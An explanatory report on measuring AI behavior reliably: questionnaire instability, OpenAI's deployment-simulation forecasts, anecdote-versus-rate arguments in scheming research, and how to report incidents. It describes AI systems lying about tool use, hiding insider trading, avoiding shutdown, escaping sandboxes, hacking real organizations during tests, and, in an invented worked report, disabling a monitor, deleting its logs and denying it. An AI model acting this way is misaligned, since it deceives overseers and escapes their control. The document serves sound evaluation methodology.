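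Researchers have often tested the stability of language models with questionnaires written for people. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) collected more than two million responses to two such questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements about traits such as extraversion, and the Short Dark Triad has 27 about manipulation, narcissism and callousness. The models rated from 1 to 5 how well each statement described them. The study covered 25 open models according to its abstract, but 29 models, including two from Anthropic, according to its methods section. The main comparisons by size cover 23.

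The researchers gave each model the statements in 250 random orders, one at a time, with the earlier statements and answers still in the conversation. They mostly used temperature 0, so the variation came mainly from the order rather than from random sampling. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on individual statements. A model that answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3.

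Larger models gave more consistent answers but also more extreme ones, and Tosato and colleagues point out that scores near the end of a scale have less room to vary. Keeping the earlier questions in the conversation made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Four models are too few to show at what size the effect reverses.

Reasoning before answering generally made the answers vary more. The researchers suggest that a model produces different justifications in different runs and then follows them to different conclusions. Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced the random share of errors in most models, but many of their tasks, unlike a personality questionnaire, had correct answers that more reasoning could help a model find.

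Other studies report good reliability. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other older models in 2,500 settings each and found satisfactory consistency on the Big Five Inventory. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and filled in an eating-disorder questionnaire in 50 separate runs. For five of the models, the standard deviation averaged 2% to 4% of the mean score. But *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* found high volatility, and a review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), calls the evidence mixed.

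Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what each study repeated. *PTCBENCH* (2026) gave the same test five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation, while Tosato and colleagues changed the order of the questions. Scores in *PTCBENCH* also changed with context. Agents built with AutoGen, a multi-agent framework, scored nearly 20 points lower on conscientiousness in several of the locations the researchers described to them.

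Studies also differ in whether they compare single answers or averages. Averaging cancels much of the random error. If each answer to a 36-question test varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average of all 36 has a standard deviation of 0.1. A questionnaire can therefore have a stable average even if many individual answers change.

A wide range of scores can also make a test look reliable, as in the blackmail example. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, with 50 runs for each combination of model, role and prompt wording. They also tested the models without an assigned role. The role accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the models' self-rated symptom scores. Consistent differences between models accounted for 0.3%, and residual variance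 made up 6.8%.

These figures show that the models followed their roles, but not that the questionnaire can be used to distinguish between models. Its reliability for that purpose would be about 0.3 / (0.3 + 6.8) = 0.04. This estimate is somewhat too low, because the leftover 6.8% includes differences between models that appear only in certain roles. In the moderate role, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 15.7 out of 36 and GPT OSS averaged 22.1. Some models' scores were also more stable than others'. With no assigned role, the standard deviation was 0.9 points for Claude and 6.3 for DeepSeek.

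### Stable answers and unstable behavior

A model's self-ratings can stay stable while its behavior changes. In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues held 18-turn conversations with the models in their roles. Between turns 6 and 18, models playing people with severe symptoms raised their own symptom scores by only 0.2 points on average. Three language models that rated the conversations scored the symptoms 3.5 points lower at turn 18 than at turn 6. These raters also agreed less as the conversations went on, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

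Self-reports can also drift. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, scores rose during a neutral conversation for four of the five models tested this way, even though they had been very stable between conversations.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared self-reports with behavior. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions, then gave them tasks that measured risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Each model did this under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and prompt. The questions and the task were in the same conversation in one version and in separate conversations in the other. The table shows how strongly the results of the two versions correlated.

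| Task | Self-report | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.59 | −0.02 |

For sycophancy, the models gave fairly similar self-reports in both versions, but their behavior in one version didn't predict their behavior in the other. The average correlation was −0.02, but there were some strong reversals. Qwen 235B had a correlation of −0.96, which random variation can't explain. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that seeing the earlier questions and answers influenced how the models behaved. The two versions are therefore different scenarios, and the low correlation reflects sensitivity to context more than chance.

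These results are discouraging for safety testers who want to replace behavioral tests with a simpler questionnaire. A model's stated intention correlated with its sycophantic behavior at 0.47 when both were measured in the same conversation, but at −0.07 in separate conversations, which are closer to how a developer would use such a questionnaire. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The Big Five questions predicted almost nothing in either setup. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more stable but did not make their behavior match those reports.

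### What counts as the same model

A retest months later may test a different model under the same name. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often successive OpenAI models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 responses. The same automated graders labeled all the responses.

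| Behavior | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rate of hateful content more than tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, halved with GPT-5.2 and then doubled with GPT-5.4. A rate measured on one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. Even models with the same version number can differ. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) scored 50 models on the main dimension along which their questionnaire answers differed. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, a gap of almost two thirds of the full range.

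Rates can also change while the model's name stays the same. When Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates, the median change was larger within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, but the largest changes were bigger between models. OpenAI updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, and users may have brought different requests, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the model itself contributed.

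Chance probably explains some of the weekly movement. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week if they were evenly spread. At 32 cases per 100,000, a typical week would contain about five cases of harassment. Chance alone could easily produce three cases in one week and seven in another, which would more than double the measured rate.

When a rate changes, the tester can narrow down the cause. If the tester saved the earlier responses, grading them again will show whether the grader has changed. The tester can also test an open model with unchanged weights on both occasions. If its rate changes too, the tester should suspect the simulated users, tools or software. For a model available through a company's interface, the tester should record the exact version, the date and any system prompt.

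When a claim is about a training method, each trained model is only one sample of the models that method can produce. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same method can produce models with different rates. This matters for research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations.

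Suppose a researcher trains three copies of a model with the same recipe but different random seeds, then tests each with 1,000 runs. The copies misbehave in 2%, 6% and 13% of runs. Treating all 3,000 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 7% plus or minus 0.9 points. But the precision of a claim about the recipe depends mainly on the number of copies, just as a claim about a population of scenarios depends on the number of scenarios. Calculated from the three copies' rates, the interval is 7% plus or minus 14 points. To narrow it, the researcher needs to train more copies, because more runs of these three would hardly help. A company that plans to release only the second copy can ignore the variation between copies.

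### Predicting ChatGPT's behavior before a release

Williams and colleagues also predicted rates before looking at them, which makes their study an unusually direct test of whether a measurement holds up. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
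3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed automated grader. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with account identifiers and identifiable information removed. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. All the conversations were from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The 20 tracked behaviors included hateful content, made-up facts and false claims to have finished a task.

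Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes; those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main analysis uses the second set.

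The researchers tested whether the simulation could predict if each behavior would become more or less common, and compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods applied, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

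These 13 cases come from seven kinds of content over three releases, so they are not independent. Three of the simulation's five extra successes concerned extremism. Challenging Prompts had found no unsafe responses on that topic from any of the models, so it predicted no change, which counted as a mistake. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, which is weaker evidence for the simulation than the percentages for all 13 cases.

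The forecasts also had to get the size of each rate right. Over three releases, they correlated with the measured rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But any method that can tell common behaviors from rare ones will get a high correlation, because the behaviors differ enormously in how common they are, from about 2 to more than 300 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the measured rates correlate at 0.88 with the forecasts and at 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

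The researchers had registered a stricter comparison with these old rates. If a forecast is f and the grader finds k cases in N responses, the forecast's penalty is

−[k · ln f + (N − k) · ln(1 − f)] / N.

The penalty is smallest when f equals k/N. Jeffreys smoothing kept every forecast above zero, which avoided the infinite penalty that a forecast of zero would get if even one case occurred.

The simulation had a lower penalty than the old rates for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66), so it failed the main registered test. It did better for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9, because old rates are hard to improve on when little has changed.

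| Behavior, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Common behaviors account for most of the average penalty. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, but it badly underestimated fabricated facts. Without that category, the overall result would favor the simulation. The registered GPT-5.2 figure for fabricated facts was also miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like worse predictors than they were. The researchers found the error after seeing the outcomes and report the corrected result, although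 it counts against their method.

### Why some forecasts were wrong

The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With samples this large, the gap can't be due to chance.

To trace such errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. This was close to a pure retest because the model, the kind of conversations and the graders were the same. If the simulation had reproduced real conditions, its results would have matched the rates in actual use, apart from chance variation.

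The extra simulation splits each error into two factors. Let A be the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, B the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations, and M the rate in actual use. Then

A/M = (A/B) × (B/M).

A/B is the error from using older conversations, and B/M is the error from the test environment. These errors can partly cancel. If older conversations raise a rate by half and the environment cuts it in half, the forecast is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the true rate, so it looks more accurate than it would with either error alone.

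Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the simulated responses worked differently from the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. More runs in the same environment would not have revealed the problem.

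Tool results are harder to reproduce because they depend on files, websites and other things that change. For a test on internal coding work, the team had a language model imitate the tools. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A second model then tried to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. A model better at telling the runs apart might still have found differences.

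Realistic conversations also reduce the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. It labeled simulated deployments as tests about as often as real conversations.

A forecast can match a later measurement even if both are wrong. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses both times, so a consistent grading error could distort both rates in the same way. The simulation covers only one response at a time, so it misses behavior that develops over several turns, though the team saw no clear improvement when it tried simulating more than one.

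Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

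## Reporting a rate instead of a striking example

Williams and colleagues could score their forecasts because each one was a rate. Much of the best-known evidence about AI misbehavior is a single transcript, often chosen because it was alarming. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticize this reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. They argue that the field is repeating mistakes researchers made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes human language, but they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

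### The signs nobody counted

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she saw a swan for the first time, she signed "water bird", which her trainers took as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. They wrote down her most impressive signs but never worked out how many such combinations would occur by chance.

Washoe could have produced a few fitting pairs of signs by chance. Her 132 signs can form 17,424 ordered pairs. Suppose that, whatever she was looking at, an observer would have thought five of those pairs described it well. If she had signed 10,000 random pairs over the years, about three would have fit. Random signing is a crude model, but nobody could rule it out without a record of the pairs that didn't fit.

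Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, documented every interaction with his chimpanzee, Nim, hoping to show that Nim could use language. When he went back over the videos, he found that the trainers were unconsciously cueing the signs they expected. One of Nim's 16-sign "sentences" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funders abandoned the field after Terrace published his results.

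Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in a famous story about GPT-4, which reportedly hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and lied to him about being blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the site for the model, which couldn't browse the web. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

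A count helps only if the definition behind it is sound. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, and DeepSeek R1 hacked the game in 8%. The researchers counted unexpected moves as hacking, reasoning that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues accept the conclusion for o3 but point out that an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

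### What one example can establish

A single well-documented example is still useful because it proves a behavior is possible. In one test, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers called their example an "existence proof" and said they did not aim to show how likely the behavior was.

An existence proof can refute a claim that something never happens. Other claims need more evidence.

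| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | One well-documented run |
| An instruction does not always prevent it | One run in which the instruction failed |
| The model does it in 5% of runs | A count and the total number of runs |
| Model A does it more often than model B | Rates for both models in the same scenarios |
| A threat of replacement causes it | Rates with and without the threat |
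| It is becoming more common | Rates at two dates, measured the same way |
| Users will often encounter it | A rate over a representative sample of real use |

For a severe harm, one example may be enough to act on. In July 2026, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude models might have reached the internet from supposedly sealed security tests, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It didn't need a rate, because pausing the tests was a small disruption compared with the risk of another break-in. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use is far more disruptive, so that decision depends more on how often the harm occurs.

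An example is more useful if the tester reports how many runs it came from. If a behavior occurs once in n runs and n is large, the exact 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 0.025/n to 5.6/n. One occurrence in 100 runs therefore gives a lower limit of about 0.025%. At that rate, a million similar uses would produce about 250 occurrences, which could justify precautions even though the estimate is very uncertain. If n is unknown, the example shows only that the rate is above zero.

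Summerfield and colleagues reply that an example may reflect only random variation. They give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. One bad call could be a mistake, and only a pattern would suggest cheating. They also reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the stakes are high. They are right that one example can't establish a rate, but a company can still take precautions against a behavior it has seen once while reporting that it doesn't know the rate.

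Reassuring examples can mislead too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that its target was real. The newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

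Anthropic later restarted the research model many times from the point where it had stopped, with another model simulating the tool results. The research model backed away in only about 5.5% of these re-runs. The simulation may have differed from the real systems, but the one reassuring transcript was probably atypical.

### Choosing the worst result of a search

Researchers often find their examples by trying many versions of a scenario. Suppose a tester writes 200 variants, each with a true rate of 1%, and runs each one ten times. The chance that a particular variant shows the behavior in at least two of its ten runs is

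1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ = 0.43%.

The chance that this happens in at least one of the 200 variants is 1 − (1 − 0.0043)²⁰⁰, or about 57%. When it does, the tester has a scenario with an apparent rate of 20%, twenty times the true rate.

A standard confidence interval does not correct for choosing a scenario because of its results. For two occurrences in ten runs, the Wilson interval is 6% to 51% and the exact interval is 2.5% to 56%, so both exclude the true rate of 1%. These formulas assume that the tester chose the scenario before seeing its results, so they don't account for the luck that raised the observed rate and made the scenario stand out.

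The tester can solve this problem by running the chosen variant another 100 times. The behavior will occur about once on average, because the new runs don't depend on the earlier luck. The tester should leave the original ten runs out of the estimate, because including them would give about three occurrences in 110 runs, or 2.7%, almost three times the true rate.

The search may still be worthwhile. Suppose 195 of the variants have a rate of 1% and the other five have a rate of 30%. Ten runs of each would produce at least two occurrences in about four of the five high-rate variants and in about one of the other 195. Fifty fresh runs of each variant with at least two occurrences would easily separate the high-rate variants from the low-rate ones, since a rate of 30% produces about 15 occurrences and a rate of 1% usually produces none or one.

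But fresh runs don't make the chosen variants representative. In this example, the variants the search finds have an average true rate of about 25%, while the average over all 200 is 1.7%. A tester who reports the 25% has to explain that it applies only to variants selected for producing the behavior, and say how many others the search covered.

### Automated searches

Some developers now automate the search. Anthropic uses a language model as an auditor, which simulates a situation and tries to elicit misaligned behavior from the model under test. After the July incidents, Anthropic had its auditor create hacking exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

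| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Approximate 95% interval for 150 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 75% to 87% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 26% to 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 24% to 39% |

Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor tries to elicit the behavior. For example, if each approach an auditor tries has a 5% chance of working, ten independent approaches give a 40% chance of at least one success, and thirty give 79%. The measured rate therefore depends on the auditor's skill and the number of approaches it tries, as well as on the tested model.

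Comparing models under the same auditor is safer than interpreting the rates on their own. The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is far too large to be chance, but Anthropic is reluctant to rank the models more finely because the results depend on details of the auditor. The models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they treated some part of the situation as fake, and the situation was in fact a simulation. None of these percentages measures how often the models would do the same in ordinary use.

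### The wording of shutdown tests

Readers can misinterpret even a rate from fresh runs of a fixed scenario if they don't know the scenario's wording. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through to shut down. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to.

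Summerfield and colleagues object that many of these scenarios give a model two conflicting instructions, to finish its task and to shut down. They compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while saying that another is better. The model might switch between the two, and nobody would call that dangerous. Researchers could test whether conflicting instructions explain the behavior by giving a model equally contradictory instructions in a harmless setting. This explanation is less convincing when the prompt clearly says which instruction takes priority and the model still overwrites the shutdown command.

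Suppose a model avoids shutdown in 30 of 100 runs when the prompt leaves the priority unclear and in 2 of 100 when the prompt says that shutting down comes first. By Newcombe's method, the 95% interval for the 28-point difference is 18 to 38 points, so the wording clearly affects the rate. The headline "Model resists shutdown 30% of the time" would leave out this effect, which is the most useful result. The two remaining cases also matter because they show that the clearer instruction does not always work.

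The two prompts are different scenarios, and a tester should report a rate for each. Testers who try many wordings and report only the one with the highest rate are selecting a result, just like the tester with 200 variants.

### Denominators in company disclosures

Anthropic found the July incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs included a break-in, a rate of one in 23,500. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) mentions three organizations and more than 141,000 runs. A reader who divided those figures would get one in 47,000, because four of the six runs attacked the same organization.

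Neither fraction is a useful estimate of how often Claude breaks into real systems. A model that could have had internet access may not have had it, and a model without a connection can't attack outside systems. If only 1,000 of the runs had an open connection, the rate among them would be 0.6%, about 140 times higher. The runs also covered different models and exercises, and the four runs that attacked the same organization came from the same exercise. To estimate Opus 4.7's rate in that exercise, a reader would need to know how many times the model attempted it with an open connection.

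The numerator also changed in August, when Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

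Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. This apparent rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the first count's one in 23,500, mainly because Anthropic searched many more transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The wider scan is good evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked many similar incidents, but it doesn't show that the models are safer than the first count suggested.

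A rate per run also depends on how long the runs last. The seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of attacking a real system in each hour, its chance over a 30-hour run would be about 3%. Rates per run therefore can't be compared directly with rates per chat response, such as those from OpenAI's deployment simulation.

Anthropic has also measured how often models try to escape a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. It used coding tasks that no model could complete without probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in 0%. These rates apply only to tasks of this kind. If one in 1,000 real tasks were like this, and Opus 5 never tried to escape during the others, its overall rate would be 0.015%. Anthropic says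 it doesn't know how often the conditions behind its simulated hacking results arise in real use, and the same uncertainty applies here. A reader would also need to know how many runs Mythos 5.1 was given to put an upper bound on its rate.

Another test of the same general behavior gives different figures. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reach outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases when something useful is outside them.

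The table shows which comparisons each of Anthropic's figures can support.

| Figure | What the denominator contains | Reasonable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 141,006 | Runs of many models and exercises that might have had internet access | A later review of similar runs with the same search |
| 7 in 481 million | A much wider set of transcripts, many with little or no opportunity for a break-in | Another scan of the same breadth |
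| 82% for Mythos 5 | Simulated exercises in which an auditor tried to elicit harm | Other models with the same auditor, for large differences |
| 15% for Opus 5 | Tasks that required probing or crossing the boundary | Other models on the same tasks |

None of these figures can be compared with the others. The 6 in 141,006 also can't be compared with the UK AI Security Institute's 10 in 122, because the two reviews covered different runs and counted different actions. The roughly 2,000-fold difference between those rates therefore doesn't show that the institute's tests made misconduct that much more common.

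When a company improves its tests, its new results may not be comparable with its old ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company has expanded its alignment tests to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. Suppose a model shows a behavior in 1% of 900 old scenarios and 15% of 100 new ones. Adding the new scenarios raises its overall rate from 1% to 2.4%, even though the model hasn't changed. To compare it with an earlier model, the developer has to run both on the full set or report results for the old scenarios separately.

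### Incidents that users post online

Examples from real use avoid one weakness of laboratory scenarios, because no researcher designed the situation to provoke misbehavior. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected more than 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X and identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Some involved behavior that researchers had previously reported only from experiments.

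Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38%, but this is not the rate of scheming in AI conversations. The researchers found the posts by searching for terms related to AI and scheming, and people are more likely to post a conversation if something strange happened in it. They also merged duplicate reports, so one incident could correspond to several posts. Calculating that rate would require the number of conversations users had with the models, including the uneventful ones they never posted.

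The number of incidents per month grew 4.9 times over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming grew 1.7 times, so greater interest in the topic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But agents may have become more widely used, or users may have become better at noticing misbehavior. If the number of agent runs had tripled, for example, the rate per run would have grown only 1.6 times, even if users had posted the same share of incidents throughout. The incidents are most useful as proof that the behavior occurs and as sources of scenarios that testers can run repeatedly.

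### A worked report

Summerfield and colleagues recommend that, with each example, researchers report how often the behavior occurred and clearly describe the circumstances. They also recommend control conditions and statistical models that account for uncertainty. The table applies this advice, along with the methods from earlier sections, to an invented test of a coding agent.

| Item | Entry in the report |
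|---|---|
| Behavior | The agent stops or edits its monitoring program without permission. Failed attempts count. Asking for permission does not. |
| Scenarios | 60 maintenance tasks, drawn at random from 400 that the testers collected before any runs. In every task, the monitor slows the work down. The testers tried no other variants and dropped none. |
| Runs | 20 per scenario, 1,200 in total, with the number fixed in advance |
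| Model and settings | Exact model version and test dates, temperature 1, full system prompt attached |
| Count | 36 runs in 7 scenarios (14, 9, 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1), none in the other 53 |
| Rate and interval | 3.0%, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 7.4%. Wilson method, with a design effect of 8.7 for repeated runs. |
| Grader | A language model flagged 61 runs. Two people read them all and confirmed 36. They also read 300 of the 1,139 unflagged runs and found no cases. |
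| Exclusions | 12 runs crashed before they finished, and the testers replaced them. |
| Control | The same tasks with a monitor that does not slow the work: 1 case in 1,200 runs |
| Typical example | Drawn at random from the 36 cases. The agent pauses the monitor, finishes the task and reports what it did. |
| Extreme example | The most serious of the 36 cases. The agent deletes the monitor's logs and denies it. No other run included a denial. |

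Without the design effect, the interval would have been 2.2% to 4.1%, which is too narrow for a claim about similar tasks. A claim about these 60 tasks alone, which NIST's AI 800-3 report would treat as a fixed benchmark, could use a narrower interval.

One task accounts for 14 of the 36 cases and has an apparent rate of 70%. The tester should run that task again before publishing the rate, because it was the highest of 60 results.

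The grader may have missed some cases. Finding none in 300 unflagged runs gives an upper bound of 1% by the rule of three, or about 11 of the 1,139. With 11 more cases, the rate would be 3.9% instead of 3.0%.

Exclusions need particular care when the behavior itself can cause them. If stopping the monitor tends to crash the test software, discarding crashed runs removes some of the cases the tester wanted to count. If all 12 crashed runs here had contained the behavior, the total would have been 48 cases in 1,212 runs, or 4.0%. The tester can check the logs of those runs and report any cases separately.

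The labels on the two examples show readers how to interpret them. If the report included only the agent that deleted the logs and lied, readers might assume that the other 35 cases were similar. That transcript still belongs in the report because it shows something the average doesn't, but its caption should give its frequency, one run in 1,200.

A researcher who finds a single alarming transcript can write a shorter report that gives the exact prompt and model version, how many runs and variants were searched, and how often the behavior recurred in fresh runs of the same scenario. If the researcher hasn't made any fresh runs, they should say so and give no rate.
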